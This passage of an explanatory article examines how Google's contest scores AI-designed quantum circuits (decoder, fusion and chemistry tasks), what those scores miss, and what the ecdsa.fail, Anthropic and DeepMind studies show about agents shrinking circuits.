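The checker draws 102,400 error patterns from the distribution that DQI would produce, averaging about 31 errors each. It also draws a random record for each pattern, so a decoder that identifies the wrong pattern still gets the sign right half the time. A decoder that always restores its qubits therefore fails half as often as it misidentifies patterns.

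A decoding failure only wastes a run, so the score charges for failures instead of forbidding them. It is

R(ε⁺) × Q² × T,

where Q is the number of qubits, T is the number of Toffolis and ε⁺ is the highest failure rate consistent with the tests at the strict confidence level described earlier. Lower scores are better. The repetition factor, R, estimates how many times more runs the user would need because the decoder sometimes fails.

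To calculate R, Khattar and colleagues call a run successful if its polynomial is at least as good as the median result of a perfect DQI circuit. A perfect circuit then succeeds at least half the time. Since failures at rate ε can change any outcome's probability by at most 2√ε, an imperfect circuit succeeds with probability at least ½ − 2√ε. Comparing the number of runs each would need to reach the same overall chance of success gives

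R(ε) = ln 2 / −ln(½ + 2√ε).

For example, ten runs with a success rate of one half leave about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding nothing acceptable. If ε is 0.01, the guaranteed success rate drops to 30 percent, and it takes about 19.4 runs to get the same chance, so R is 1.94.

| Certified failure rate, ε⁺ | Repetition factor, R |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.02 |
| 0.0001 | 1.06 |
| 0.00087 (no failures in 102,400 tests) | 1.19 |
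| 0.001 | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 1.94 |
| 0.0625 or more | No finite score |

No entry can reach the first two rows, so even a decoder that never fails has an R of about 1.19. Because of this minimum, rare failures increase R by a fairly small proportion. A decoder that fails ten of the tests has an R of about 1.23, so a shortcut that causes those failures is worthwhile if it saves more than about 3 percent of the Toffoli gates.

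The cut-off is 1/16 because at that value 2√ε equals one half and the guaranteed success rate falls to zero. The checker uses the certified limit instead of the observed rate, so an entry reaches the cut-off when it fails a little over 5 percent of its tests.

The choice of the median also matters. A perfect circuit tuned for the best average would reach 2,393 points in only about 3 percent of runs, or about once in 35. The formula subtracts 2√ε from that rate, which is nearly 6 percentage points even for a decoder with no failures in the tests, so it couldn't guarantee any success at that score. The real loss would probably be much smaller, but R doesn't measure the slowdown in a record-setting demonstration.

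If the baseline passes every test, its score is about 2.4 × 10¹³. Because the formula squares the number of qubits, removing one qubit from the baseline improves the score about as much as removing 6,000 Toffolis.

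## What the scores count and what they leave out

Entrants in all three tasks compete to make circuits smaller, which can mean using fewer logical qubits (Q), using fewer Toffoli gates (T), or reducing depth, the length of the longest chain of gates that must run one after another. Extra hardware can speed up a circuit more when its depth is lower. Another measure, space-time volume, is the space a calculation takes up on the machine multiplied by its running time. The owner of a quantum computer would care most about physical qubits and running time, which depend on all of these measures and on the hardware.

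Suppose two circuits do the same job. Circuit A has a million Toffoli gates and can run ten of them at a time. Circuit B has 600,000 but must run them one at a time, and it needs more qubits than A.

| Measure | Circuit A | Circuit B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits, Q | 100 | 150 | A |
| Toffoli gates, T | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | B |
| Toffoli depth | 100,000 | 600,000 | A |
| Q × T | 100 million | 90 million | B |
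| Q² × T | 10 billion | 13.5 billion | A |
| Time with one factory | 138 seconds | 83 seconds | B |
| Time with 100 factories | 1.4 seconds | 6 seconds | A |

The times assume the factory described earlier, which supplies one Toffoli every 138 cycles at code distance 25. Huggins, Khattar and colleagues (2025), in *The FLuid Allocation of Surface code Qubits (FLASQ) cost model*, assume a cycle takes one microsecond on superconducting hardware. They also assume a reaction time of ten microseconds for the machine to measure a qubit, process the result and act on it. Each Toffoli involves such a measurement, and the next Toffoli in a chain may depend on the result.

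With one factory, both circuits spend most of their time waiting for Toffolis, so B finishes first. With a hundred, B can't use most of the supply, because its 600,000 reaction times add up to six seconds. The two circuits tie at about 23 factories. A hundred factories would occupy as much space as about 7,200 logical qubits, so A finishes first only on a very large machine.

### Trading qubits for gates

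The fusion score multiplies qubits by gates, so halving the qubits while doubling the gates leaves the score unchanged. The decoder score multiplies the square of the number of qubits by the number of gates, so the same change halves it. The qubits are probably squared because the decoder is meant for an early demonstration, when logical qubits will be scarce.

Choosing between Q × T and Q² × T, where Q is the number of qubits and T the number of Toffoli gates, can reverse a ranking. Babbush and colleagues reported two circuits for their attack on Bitcoin's signatures, one with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffolis, and another with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million. If those limits are the actual counts, the second circuit is about 6 percent better by Q × T, but the first is about 13 percent better by Q² × T.

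The chemistry score is the product of the qubit count, the Toffoli count and a third number, λ_eff. λ_eff depends on how the entrant approximates the molecule's energy, and the number of times the simulation has to repeat the circuit is proportional to it. A 1 percent cut in any of the three has the same effect on the score. However, the table-lookup circuits that entrants submit share scratch space with two other parts of the simulation, and only the largest of their requirements counts, so removing scratch qubits from a lookup circuit gains nothing if another part needs more. Each lookup circuit is also limited to 128 qubits. Khattar and colleagues say that in their earlier estimates this limit gave a balance between physical qubits and running time, such as 200,000 physical qubits and less than a day.

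The value of removing a qubit depends on what else the machine has to store. In the fusion simulation, the positions of 218 electrons, with three ten-bit coordinates each, take up 6,540 qubits. The machine has to protect all of them while it works on one pair, but the score doesn't count them. If it did, removing a qubit from the baseline would improve the score only slightly more than removing one Toffoli, whereas now it improves the score as much as removing 31.

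Including the electron positions in the qubit count could change which design is best. Keeping about 2,000 qubits from the forward calculation, as Rubin and colleagues suggest, would avoid the Toffolis in the reverse pass. If 2,000 qubits were enough for the contest's finer grid, the Toffoli count would fall from 7,988 to about 4,100. The contest score would still be about four times worse than the baseline's. But with the electron positions included, the wider design would be better, with qubits times Toffolis at about 35 million, against 54 million for the baseline.

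### Designs that score badly

A single score can also rank a circuit poorly even if it is the only one that would fit on a small machine. One entry to the ecdsa.fail challenge used 825 qubits and 489 million Toffolis, while the best-scoring circuit at the time used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffolis. The 825-qubit circuit's Q × T score is about 270 times worse, and squaring the qubit count only reduces that to about 190 times. Yet of the two, a machine with 1,000 logical qubits could run only the 825-qubit circuit.

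The organizers therefore kept separate tracks for low qubit counts and low Toffoli counts. Long and colleagues warn that a single score may discourage designs that have to score worse before they can improve. They also note that their score ignores parallelism, so two circuits with the same Q and T tie even if one could run much faster. Google's scores ignore parallelism too, and a team with plenty of qubits but little time could easily prefer a circuit that ranks low.

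### Gates that don't always run

The fusion score uses the average number of Toffolis executed, which can be lower than the number in the file because some gates run only after certain measurement results. For example, a circuit might have 1,000 Toffolis that always run and a 200-Toffoli cleanup that runs only if a measurement gives 1, which happens half the time. The file contains 1,200 Toffolis, but the circuit executes 1,100 on average.

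This reduction doesn't apply to Toffolis controlled only by qubits. Such a gate may leave a particular basis state unchanged, but the machine still has to perform it because it may change other states in the superposition.

The average predicts total work well when a circuit runs many times. Over the 23,653 electron pairs in the fusion simulation, the circuit in this example would execute about 26 million Toffolis, and chance would typically change that by only about 15,000. The average is less useful for a machine on a fixed schedule, which has to leave time for the cleanup even when it isn't needed. The machine also has to wait for the measurement result before it either runs or skips the cleanup, so a design that saves gates this way may lose time.

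Luck can also affect the average. At ecdsa.fail, the search for favorable tests could find inputs on which the same circuit executed fewer Toffolis. Google's secret salt guards against this too.

### Why use such simple counts?

Simple counts are fast to compute and make entries easy to compare. An agent can get a score as soon as the simulator finishes, without working out where each qubit should go on a chip.

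The scores also aren't tied to one kind of hardware, which matters because physical estimates vary widely. Long and colleagues cite an estimate by Cain and colleagues that a machine made of movable atoms, using a more compact error-correcting code than the surface code, could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key with as few as 10,000 physical qubits. Babbush and colleagues' narrower circuit would need about 1.5 million at the surface-code rate of 1,250 physical qubits per logical qubit, not counting factories.

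Counting T and Toffoli gates has also worked well. Huggins and colleagues credit this focus with reducing the T counts of standard benchmarks by many orders of magnitude. That focus made sense when producing these gates took up most of a machine's resources. Gidney and Fowler calculated in 2019 that their factory could make algorithms limited by Toffoli gates up to five times faster.

### What the counts miss

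That justification is getting weaker. A new method called magic state cultivation prepares the helper state for a T gate in a small area near where the machine uses it. Huggins and colleagues say that preparing a helper state this way takes resources comparable to those for a Clifford gate. Clifford gates and routing (connecting distant qubits) then become the main use of resources.

On a surface-code chip, only neighboring physical qubits can interact, so a CNOT between distant logical qubits needs a path of spare logical qubits between them. Huggins and colleagues measure the space and time this uses in blocks. One block is the space of one logical qubit for d cycles, where d is the code distance. They estimate five blocks for each step between the two qubits.

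If the reference decoder's 1,893 qubits sat on a square grid, two randomly chosen ones would be about 29 steps apart, and a CNOT between them would take about 145 blocks. Gidney and Fowler's factory uses about 400 blocks to produce the state for one Toffoli. Three such CNOTs could therefore use more blocks than producing that state, though a good layout would put frequently interacting qubits near each other.

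CNOTs do not affect the contest score. Khattar and colleagues' speed figures imply that the reference decoder has nearly 90 million instructions, of which fewer than 6 million are Toffolis. An entrant who replaced one Toffoli with a thousand CNOTs would get a better score but might well make the circuit slower on a real machine.

Hamming weight phasing has this kind of problem. To rotate the phases of many qubits by the same angle, a circuit can count how many of them are 1 and then rotate only the few qubits that hold the total. This saves T gates, but the counting needs extra qubits and connections. Huggins and colleagues conclude that it will be hard to benefit from the method on early error-corrected machines.

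Their own model, FLASQ, estimates a circuit's running time as

max(V/A, tD).

V is the volume of spare space and time the gates need, A is the number of spare logical qubits, t is the reaction time, and D is the length of the longest chain of measurements in which each has to wait for the one before it. The first term usually matters most on a small machine, and the second matters when there are many spare qubits.

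One of their examples simulates 121 interacting magnetic spins on a machine with 160 logical qubits, leaving 39 spare. Using another 20 as scratch qubits would leave only 19, and the same work would take about twice as long, but Q × T would rise by only 17 percent. On a machine this full, an extra qubit adds much more to the running time than Q × T suggests, whereas in the fusion simulation it adds much less.

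FLASQ is an approximation that assumes spare space is always available where a gate needs it and does not account for congestion. For the 121-spin simulation, it predicts 55,995 time steps, 24 percent fewer than the 73,810 in a version that the researchers laid out by hand. For a second simulation, it predicts 235,284 against 270,900, or 13 percent fewer. Errors of this size could easily be larger than the gap between two good entries, although Huggins and colleagues expect the model to be more reliable for comparing related circuits.

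Reaction time also depends on the decoder, the ordinary computer that works out which physical errors have occurred. This decoding is separate from the Reed-Solomon decoding in the second task. A slow decoder delays every gate that depends on a measurement result, and none of the contest's scores includes that delay.

### One problem size

Google's baseline for the fusion task works for coordinates of different lengths. Its first stage, which shifts out leading zeros, takes n(n + 2) Toffolis for n-bit coordinates, or 48 for six bits and 120 for ten. A fusion entry is a list of gates for ten-bit coordinates only, so it may depend on a shortcut that stays within the tolerance for those inputs but fails on a finer grid.

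This could soon become a problem for the decoder. If better classical attacks made the current optimization problem too easy, researchers might move from 70 coefficients to 90. The decoder would then have to correct 45 errors instead of 35, from a syndrome of 1,080 qubits instead of 840. The winning circuit couldn't do that, even with a few gates changed. The table in the chemistry task describes one molecule, so a different molecule needs a new table and new circuits.

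An entrant may have written a program that can generate circuits for other sizes, and the ideas behind a winning circuit may carry over even if its gates don't, but neither earns points. Human researchers usually publish a construction for any size, with a formula for the resources it needs. Khattar and colleagues suggest circuit generators with proofs for later entries, and these would provide both.

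### Scoring for a particular machine

To account for hardware requirements, Khattar and colleagues propose still using the kickmix simulator to check that circuits work, but scoring them with a cost model for a specific error-correction architecture. Agents could then optimize the arithmetic, qubit layout and gate timing together to reduce the number of physical qubits and the running time.

Speed shouldn't be a serious obstacle, because a model like FLASQ mostly adds up the resources each gate uses and finds the longest chain of measurements, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. But entrants would have to specify where each logical qubit sits, and the organizers would have to choose an error-correcting code, an error rate, a reaction time and a machine size. A circuit tuned to those choices might do poorly on other hardware.

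A more detailed score would also give agents more to exploit. The chemistry task already relies on formulas to estimate the resources needed for the parts that the simulator can't run, and Khattar and colleagues had to set minimum values for two of the quantities used to calculate λ_eff. Without these minimums, an entrant could have improved their score by describing the molecule with numbers that made those quantities artificially small.

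## What is known about how far AI agents can shrink circuits

Google's competition depends on the idea that a fast automatic checker lets AI agents, and people without specialist training, improve circuits that experts designed. Public evidence for this comes mainly from the ecdsa.fail challenge, DeepMind's project with formal proofs, and a study by researchers at Anthropic, Harvard University and the quantum-computing company QuEra. All three report large savings, but it's hard to tell how much of each saving is due to the agents and how much to a starting circuit that nobody had optimized very hard.

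Automated search for smaller circuits predates these projects. AlphaTensor-Quantum, which DeepMind researchers and others published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, used reinforcement learning, in which a program practices on a problem and is rewarded for better answers, in this case ones with fewer T gates. Three of its authors later worked on the project with proofs. Khattar and colleagues group AlphaTensor-Quantum with the optimizers mentioned earlier that only rework small circuits. Long and colleagues note that the ecdsa.fail contestants instead used off-the-shelf language-model agents with no special training for the task.

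### The ecdsa.fail challenge

In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues at Google lowered the estimated resources needed for a quantum attack on Bitcoin's signatures. Their abstract on Google Research gives fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates for the whole attack, or fewer than 1,450 qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. According to Long and colleagues, this was a two- to threefold improvement on earlier published estimates. Google kept the circuits secret but released the simulator and the tests it had used to check them.

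The organizers of ecdsa.fail built a public contest on that software. Contestants worked on one step that the attack repeats many times, and their score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. The starting circuit scored 10.75 billion. By 26 July, eight weeks after the challenge opened, the best score was 1.496 billion, 86 percent lower. More than 100 people had contributed by then, and the organizers had accepted over 400 improvements. A later entry scored 1.259 billion.

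Google's reported score for the same step was 2.993 billion, about twice that of the best circuit in July. The contest's starting circuit was 3.6 times worse than Google's, so a factor of 3.6 in the roughly sevenfold improvement went to catching up with Google's specialists. The remaining factor of about 2 was an improvement on their result.

Even the factor of 2 is approximate, because Google published upper limits instead of exact counts. The 2.993 billion figure is the product of two of those limits, 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffolis, so the actual product could be lower. The contest also supplied one of the circuit's two main inputs as ordinary data, whereas in the full attack that input is in a superposition.

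When Long and colleagues adapted the July circuit for the full attack, it needed 30 percent more Toffoli gates. Adjusted for occasional failures, its score is 1.961 billion, about a third below Google's figure. The rules for counting gates and judging correctness differ too, so they don't claim to have formally beaten Google's circuit.

With those reservations, this is strong evidence that people working with agents and a checker could match leading specialists within two months, and probably do somewhat better. The evidence about non-specialists is weaker. Besides the professional cryptographic engineers, the paper's co-authors include Pierre-Luc Dallaire-Demers, who had already published a forecast of when quantum computers could break elliptic-curve keys. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents complemented human judgment. People steered the searches, and everyone could build on the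 best public circuit, so a newcomer's improvement might rest on months of work by experts.

### Withholding a circuit but publishing its checker

Google withheld its circuits as a form of responsible disclosure, the practice of giving defenders time to fix a weakness before publishing details that would help an attacker. It instead published the zero-knowledge proof described earlier.

The secrecy wasn't effective for long. Outsiders knew from the published figures what score was possible, and they could use the checker to test each attempt quickly. Within about four months, the contestants had published circuits with lower reported counts. A researcher named Schrottenloher had also published a complete design with figures comparable to Google's.

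Google could hardly have kept the checker secret as well, because a proof that a hidden circuit passes a test is worth little unless people can inspect the test. Publishing only the estimate would have given searchers less help, but nobody outside the company could have verified the claim.

A reasonable argument for publishing these circuits is that nobody has a quantum computer that can run the attack, and organizations need accurate estimates to decide how quickly to replace vulnerable cryptography. Long and colleagues cite a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, that proposes discouraging the affected algorithms after 2030 and banning them after 2035. The argument against is that a smaller circuit would let an attacker succeed with a smaller machine, perhaps before everyone has switched, and nobody can take back a published circuit. Google's March abstract already put the requirement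 at fewer than half a million physical qubits, with a running time of minutes.

Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both Google's March paper and the ecdsa.fail paper, so the group that withheld the circuits overlapped with the group that ran the open search.

The Kaggle competition mostly avoids this problem because none of its tasks involves attacking cryptography. Methods from one field can still be used in another. For example, the dialog method appears both in Google's work on the Reed-Solomon decoder and in many of the best ecdsa.fail circuits.

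### Eight circuits from Anthropic and Harvard

A week before Google's paper, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar search across eight tasks with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), the researchers gave the model a plain-language specification of each circuit and an automated evaluator, and it worked "largely on its own".

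The model wrote Python programs that generate circuits. The evaluator checked each circuit's output, phase and scratch qubits, then returned any errors and a score equal to the number of qubits times the number of Toffoli gates. The model then revised its design and tried again. The search followed several approaches in parallel and kept the useful candidates.

In seven of the eight tasks, the new circuits needed fewer qubits and fewer Toffolis than the best published ones. The eighth task was modular inversion, a division-like calculation that accounts for most of the work in the elliptic-curve step. After 53 hours, the search found a new design for it that uses 17 times fewer gates than the earlier design with the fewest qubits, but 12 percent more qubits. Eurasia Review points out that other earlier designs already used fewer gates, with substantially more qubits, so the 17-fold reduction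 is relative to only one earlier design.

林 (2026) reported in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* that Gu and colleagues also made their code and evaluator public. Anyone can therefore rerun the checks. The release includes elliptic-curve circuits of the kind Google withheld in March, although the ecdsa.fail circuits were already public by October.

#### Two figures for decoders

The largest improvement comes from a decoder for decoded quantum interferometry, the optimization method behind Google's second task. The Vanguard USA, citing a table in Quantum Computing Report, reports that the number of qubits times the number of gates fell more than 9,100-fold. It also reports that a Reed-Solomon decoder uses one-twelfth as many gates as Google's previous construction.

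The 9,100-fold total reduction and the twelvefold reduction in gates must have different baselines, and they may even describe different decoders. In the 9,100-fold case, the number of qubits fell from about 190,000 to 2,395, a factor of about 79, so the number of gates must have fallen by a factor of about 115, not twelve, to account for the rest.

For Google's competition, the twelvefold reduction is much more informative than the 9,100-fold one. The 9,100-fold reduction started from 190,000 qubits, about a hundred times as many as the 1,893 in the circuit Google supplied, so it is a poor guide to how much entrants can improve on that circuit. If the twelvefold reduction applies at the contest's problem size, it would bring Google's 2025 decoder from about 5.2 million Toffolis to roughly 430,000.

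The improved decoder is also less reliable. According to Eurasia Review, it fails on about one input in 10,000 because it reserves only 19 temporary qubits instead of the worst-case 665. The reserve is only part of the circuit's memory, so these figures aren't qubit totals for the whole circuit.

#### What the model did badly

Anthropic reported that in early experiments Claude second-guessed apparent improvements and tended to prefer well-known approaches. The researchers therefore made it develop several approaches in parallel and occasionally told it to think more broadly, including during the 53-hour run. These interventions were small, but someone had to notice that the search had become too narrow.

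Random tests and a simple score have the same limits here as in Google's contest, and nobody has run any of these circuits on a quantum computer.

Khattar and colleagues say they developed their benchmarks independently of this study, although the two sets of benchmarks overlap heavily. Both include Reed-Solomon decoding, the repulsion between charged particles, and table lookups for chemistry. Two groups found large savings on similar problems at the same time, which makes it less likely that either result was a fluke.

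### DeepMind's agents and their proofs

In November, Shirobokov and colleagues reported five more sets of improvements, found by agents running on Google's Gemini 4 model and backed by the Lean proofs described earlier. The researchers gave the agents general instructions to optimize but no specific ideas. Teams of agents recorded verified solutions, partial results and dead ends on a shared wiki. They also held scheduled conferences to criticize one another's proposals.

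The agents improved on the earlier results by very different amounts:

| Problem | Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function | Qubits × T gates | More than 290-fold |
| Stopping power of fusion fuel | Qubits × T gates | 11.8-fold |
| Motion of a molecule after absorbing light | Qubits × T gates | 8.2-fold |
| Energy levels of cytochrome P450, a drug-processing enzyme | Qubits × T gates | 2.5-fold |
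| Finding all marked items in a list | Rounds of parallel queries | Up to 2.6-fold |

The arcsine result is the closest thing to a test of the competition's premise. The first stage, the search among kickmix circuits, gave a reduction of about 260-fold, and the later stage with proofs saved only a further 11 percent. Almost all the gain therefore came while a fast checker was available. This doesn't prove the checker was responsible, because the easiest savings tend to come first in any search.

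Agents can also make progress without a fast simulator. The number of steps in the fusion simulation depends on a quantity that came mostly, more than 90 percent, from electric forces involving the electrons. To handle these forces, the agents switched to describing the electrons by position instead of momentum, so the calculation could exploit the Pauli exclusion principle. This reduced the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, but each step used 1.42 times as many T gates. The agents also cut the number of logical qubits from 5,650 to 4,338.

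The switch to positions is a new way to organize the calculation, and researchers would normally publish such a change as an algorithmic advance in its own right. Other gains came from recombining known ideas. Part of the improvement in the search problem, for example, came from combining published methods, although the largest gains there used a new mechanism.

### How much of the gain is due to a weak baseline?

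The size of a reduction depends as much on the old circuit as on the new one. In the case of the 290-fold arcsine improvement, the published circuit probably left a great deal of room for improvement. It used a general method for approximating functions with polynomials, and it was less accurate than the new circuit, with an error of about one in a million compared with one in eight million for the new one.

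By contrast, on the task of finding one marked item in a list, the agents matched the best published methods but did not beat them when the list had only one marked item or the computer could make only one query at a time. When there were several marked items and the computer could make several queries at once, the agents improved on those methods by at most 22 percent. These problems are better studied, so there may have been less room for improvement.

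The chemistry results show the same pattern. In both the Anthropic and DeepMind studies, the smallest reduction in qubits times gates was for a chemistry problem, at 4.1-fold and 2.5-fold. Human researchers had already worked on quantum chemistry for years. According to Anthropic's summary in The Vanguard USA, eight years of work by many research groups cut the estimated number of Toffoli gates for FeMo-co, the molecule in Google's chemistry task, from about 50 trillion in 2017 to about 340 million. That's a reduction of nearly 150,000-fold, mostly without agents. Reductions this large are apparently normal when people first start to optimize a quantum calculation, and an agent that joins late has less left to save.

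A small reduction from a strong baseline can therefore be better evidence of skill than a large reduction from a weak one. By that standard, the 1.5- to 2-fold reduction relative to Google's secret circuit is among the more impressive results, because Google's specialists had just made a serious attempt at the same problem. The 2.5-fold reduction for cytochrome P450 is impressive for a similar reason.

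Shirobokov and colleagues partly addressed the problem by updating older baselines with later improvements from the literature, which kept the agents from getting credit for savings that other people had already found. The fusion baseline still came from a 2024 journal article, so some of the 11.8-fold reduction may reflect how little anyone had worked on that simulation since.

The same caution applies to Google's contest, whose decoder baseline uses about 10 percent more Toffolis than Google's 2025 version. An entrant who beat the baseline by that much might only have matched published work.

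### Google's sealed solutions

Google already has better circuits than the ones it gave entrants. Khattar and colleagues write that their internal results show all three benchmarks "can be further improved beyond the circuits reported to date". This sentence comes directly after their discussion of Gu and colleagues' study, so the circuits "reported to date" presumably include the ones in that study.

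Google's researchers give no scores, and an improvement of 1 percent would make their claim true. They also don't make clear which formula they used. Gu and colleagues minimized the number of qubits times the number of Toffoli gates, while Google's decoder score squares the number of qubits. A circuit that Google's agents designed for Google's formula could easily score better on it than a circuit designed for a different one, without being better overall. Still, the researchers have promised to publish their solutions, so they would soon be embarrassed if the claim were false.

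Google has published a SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint, of the solution file from its best internal run on each benchmark. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. When Google releases its solutions, anyone can hash the files and compare the results with the hashes in the October paper. A match will show that Google had those exact files when it published the hashes and didn't improve them later by borrowing from entrants.

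Google runs the contest and receives every entry, so without the hashes, people might suspect that any excellent solution it released at the end drew on those entries.

But no one can judge a circuit's quality from the hashes, because a file's hash looks equally random whether the file contains a brilliant circuit, a terrible one, or none at all. The hashes also don't show whether an agent or a person designed the solution, how much computing the search used, or whether Google chose its best run. Until the files are public, Google's statement is the only evidence that they exist.

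Google could have offered stronger evidence with a zero-knowledge proof like the one from March, establishing a score without revealing the design. The proof would also have given entrants a target, which might have helped them, as Google's published figures did at ecdsa.fail.

### What an open contest adds

It's fair to ask why a laboratory needs the public, since Anthropic, Google and DeepMind can all run this kind of search themselves, with more computing power than most entrants have. The DeepMind teams could even build on each other's work, which is what makes an open contest productive. Each new team could start from the best verified solution on the wiki and read about earlier failures.

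One reason is variety. Claude tends to use familiar approaches, which suggests that many copies of one model may try the same things. The ecdsa.fail contestants used different models and ways of working. The 1.259 billion score, 16 percent better than the July record, came from a new technique that someone introduced after the organizers had frozen the data for their paper. But variety is limited, because most entrants probably rely on the same few leading models.

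A public contest also leaves better evidence than a laboratory's paper, which usually describes only the runs the laboratory chose to report. Long and colleagues released the circuits, the submission history and the frozen leaderboard, and they classified 400 changes by the main technique involved. Researchers can use that record to see where progress came from and which ideas failed.

The contest will also let outsiders' circuits be compared with Google's own, which Google finalized in October, before outsiders had worked on its exact tasks, and will reveal after the last entry. If the best entries are clearly smaller, outsiders will have found improvements that a well-equipped laboratory missed. But they'll have had more time and possibly newer models, so a narrow win wouldn't show that open search is better. If Google's circuits are still the smallest, the public will have received mostly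 what Google could have published in October.
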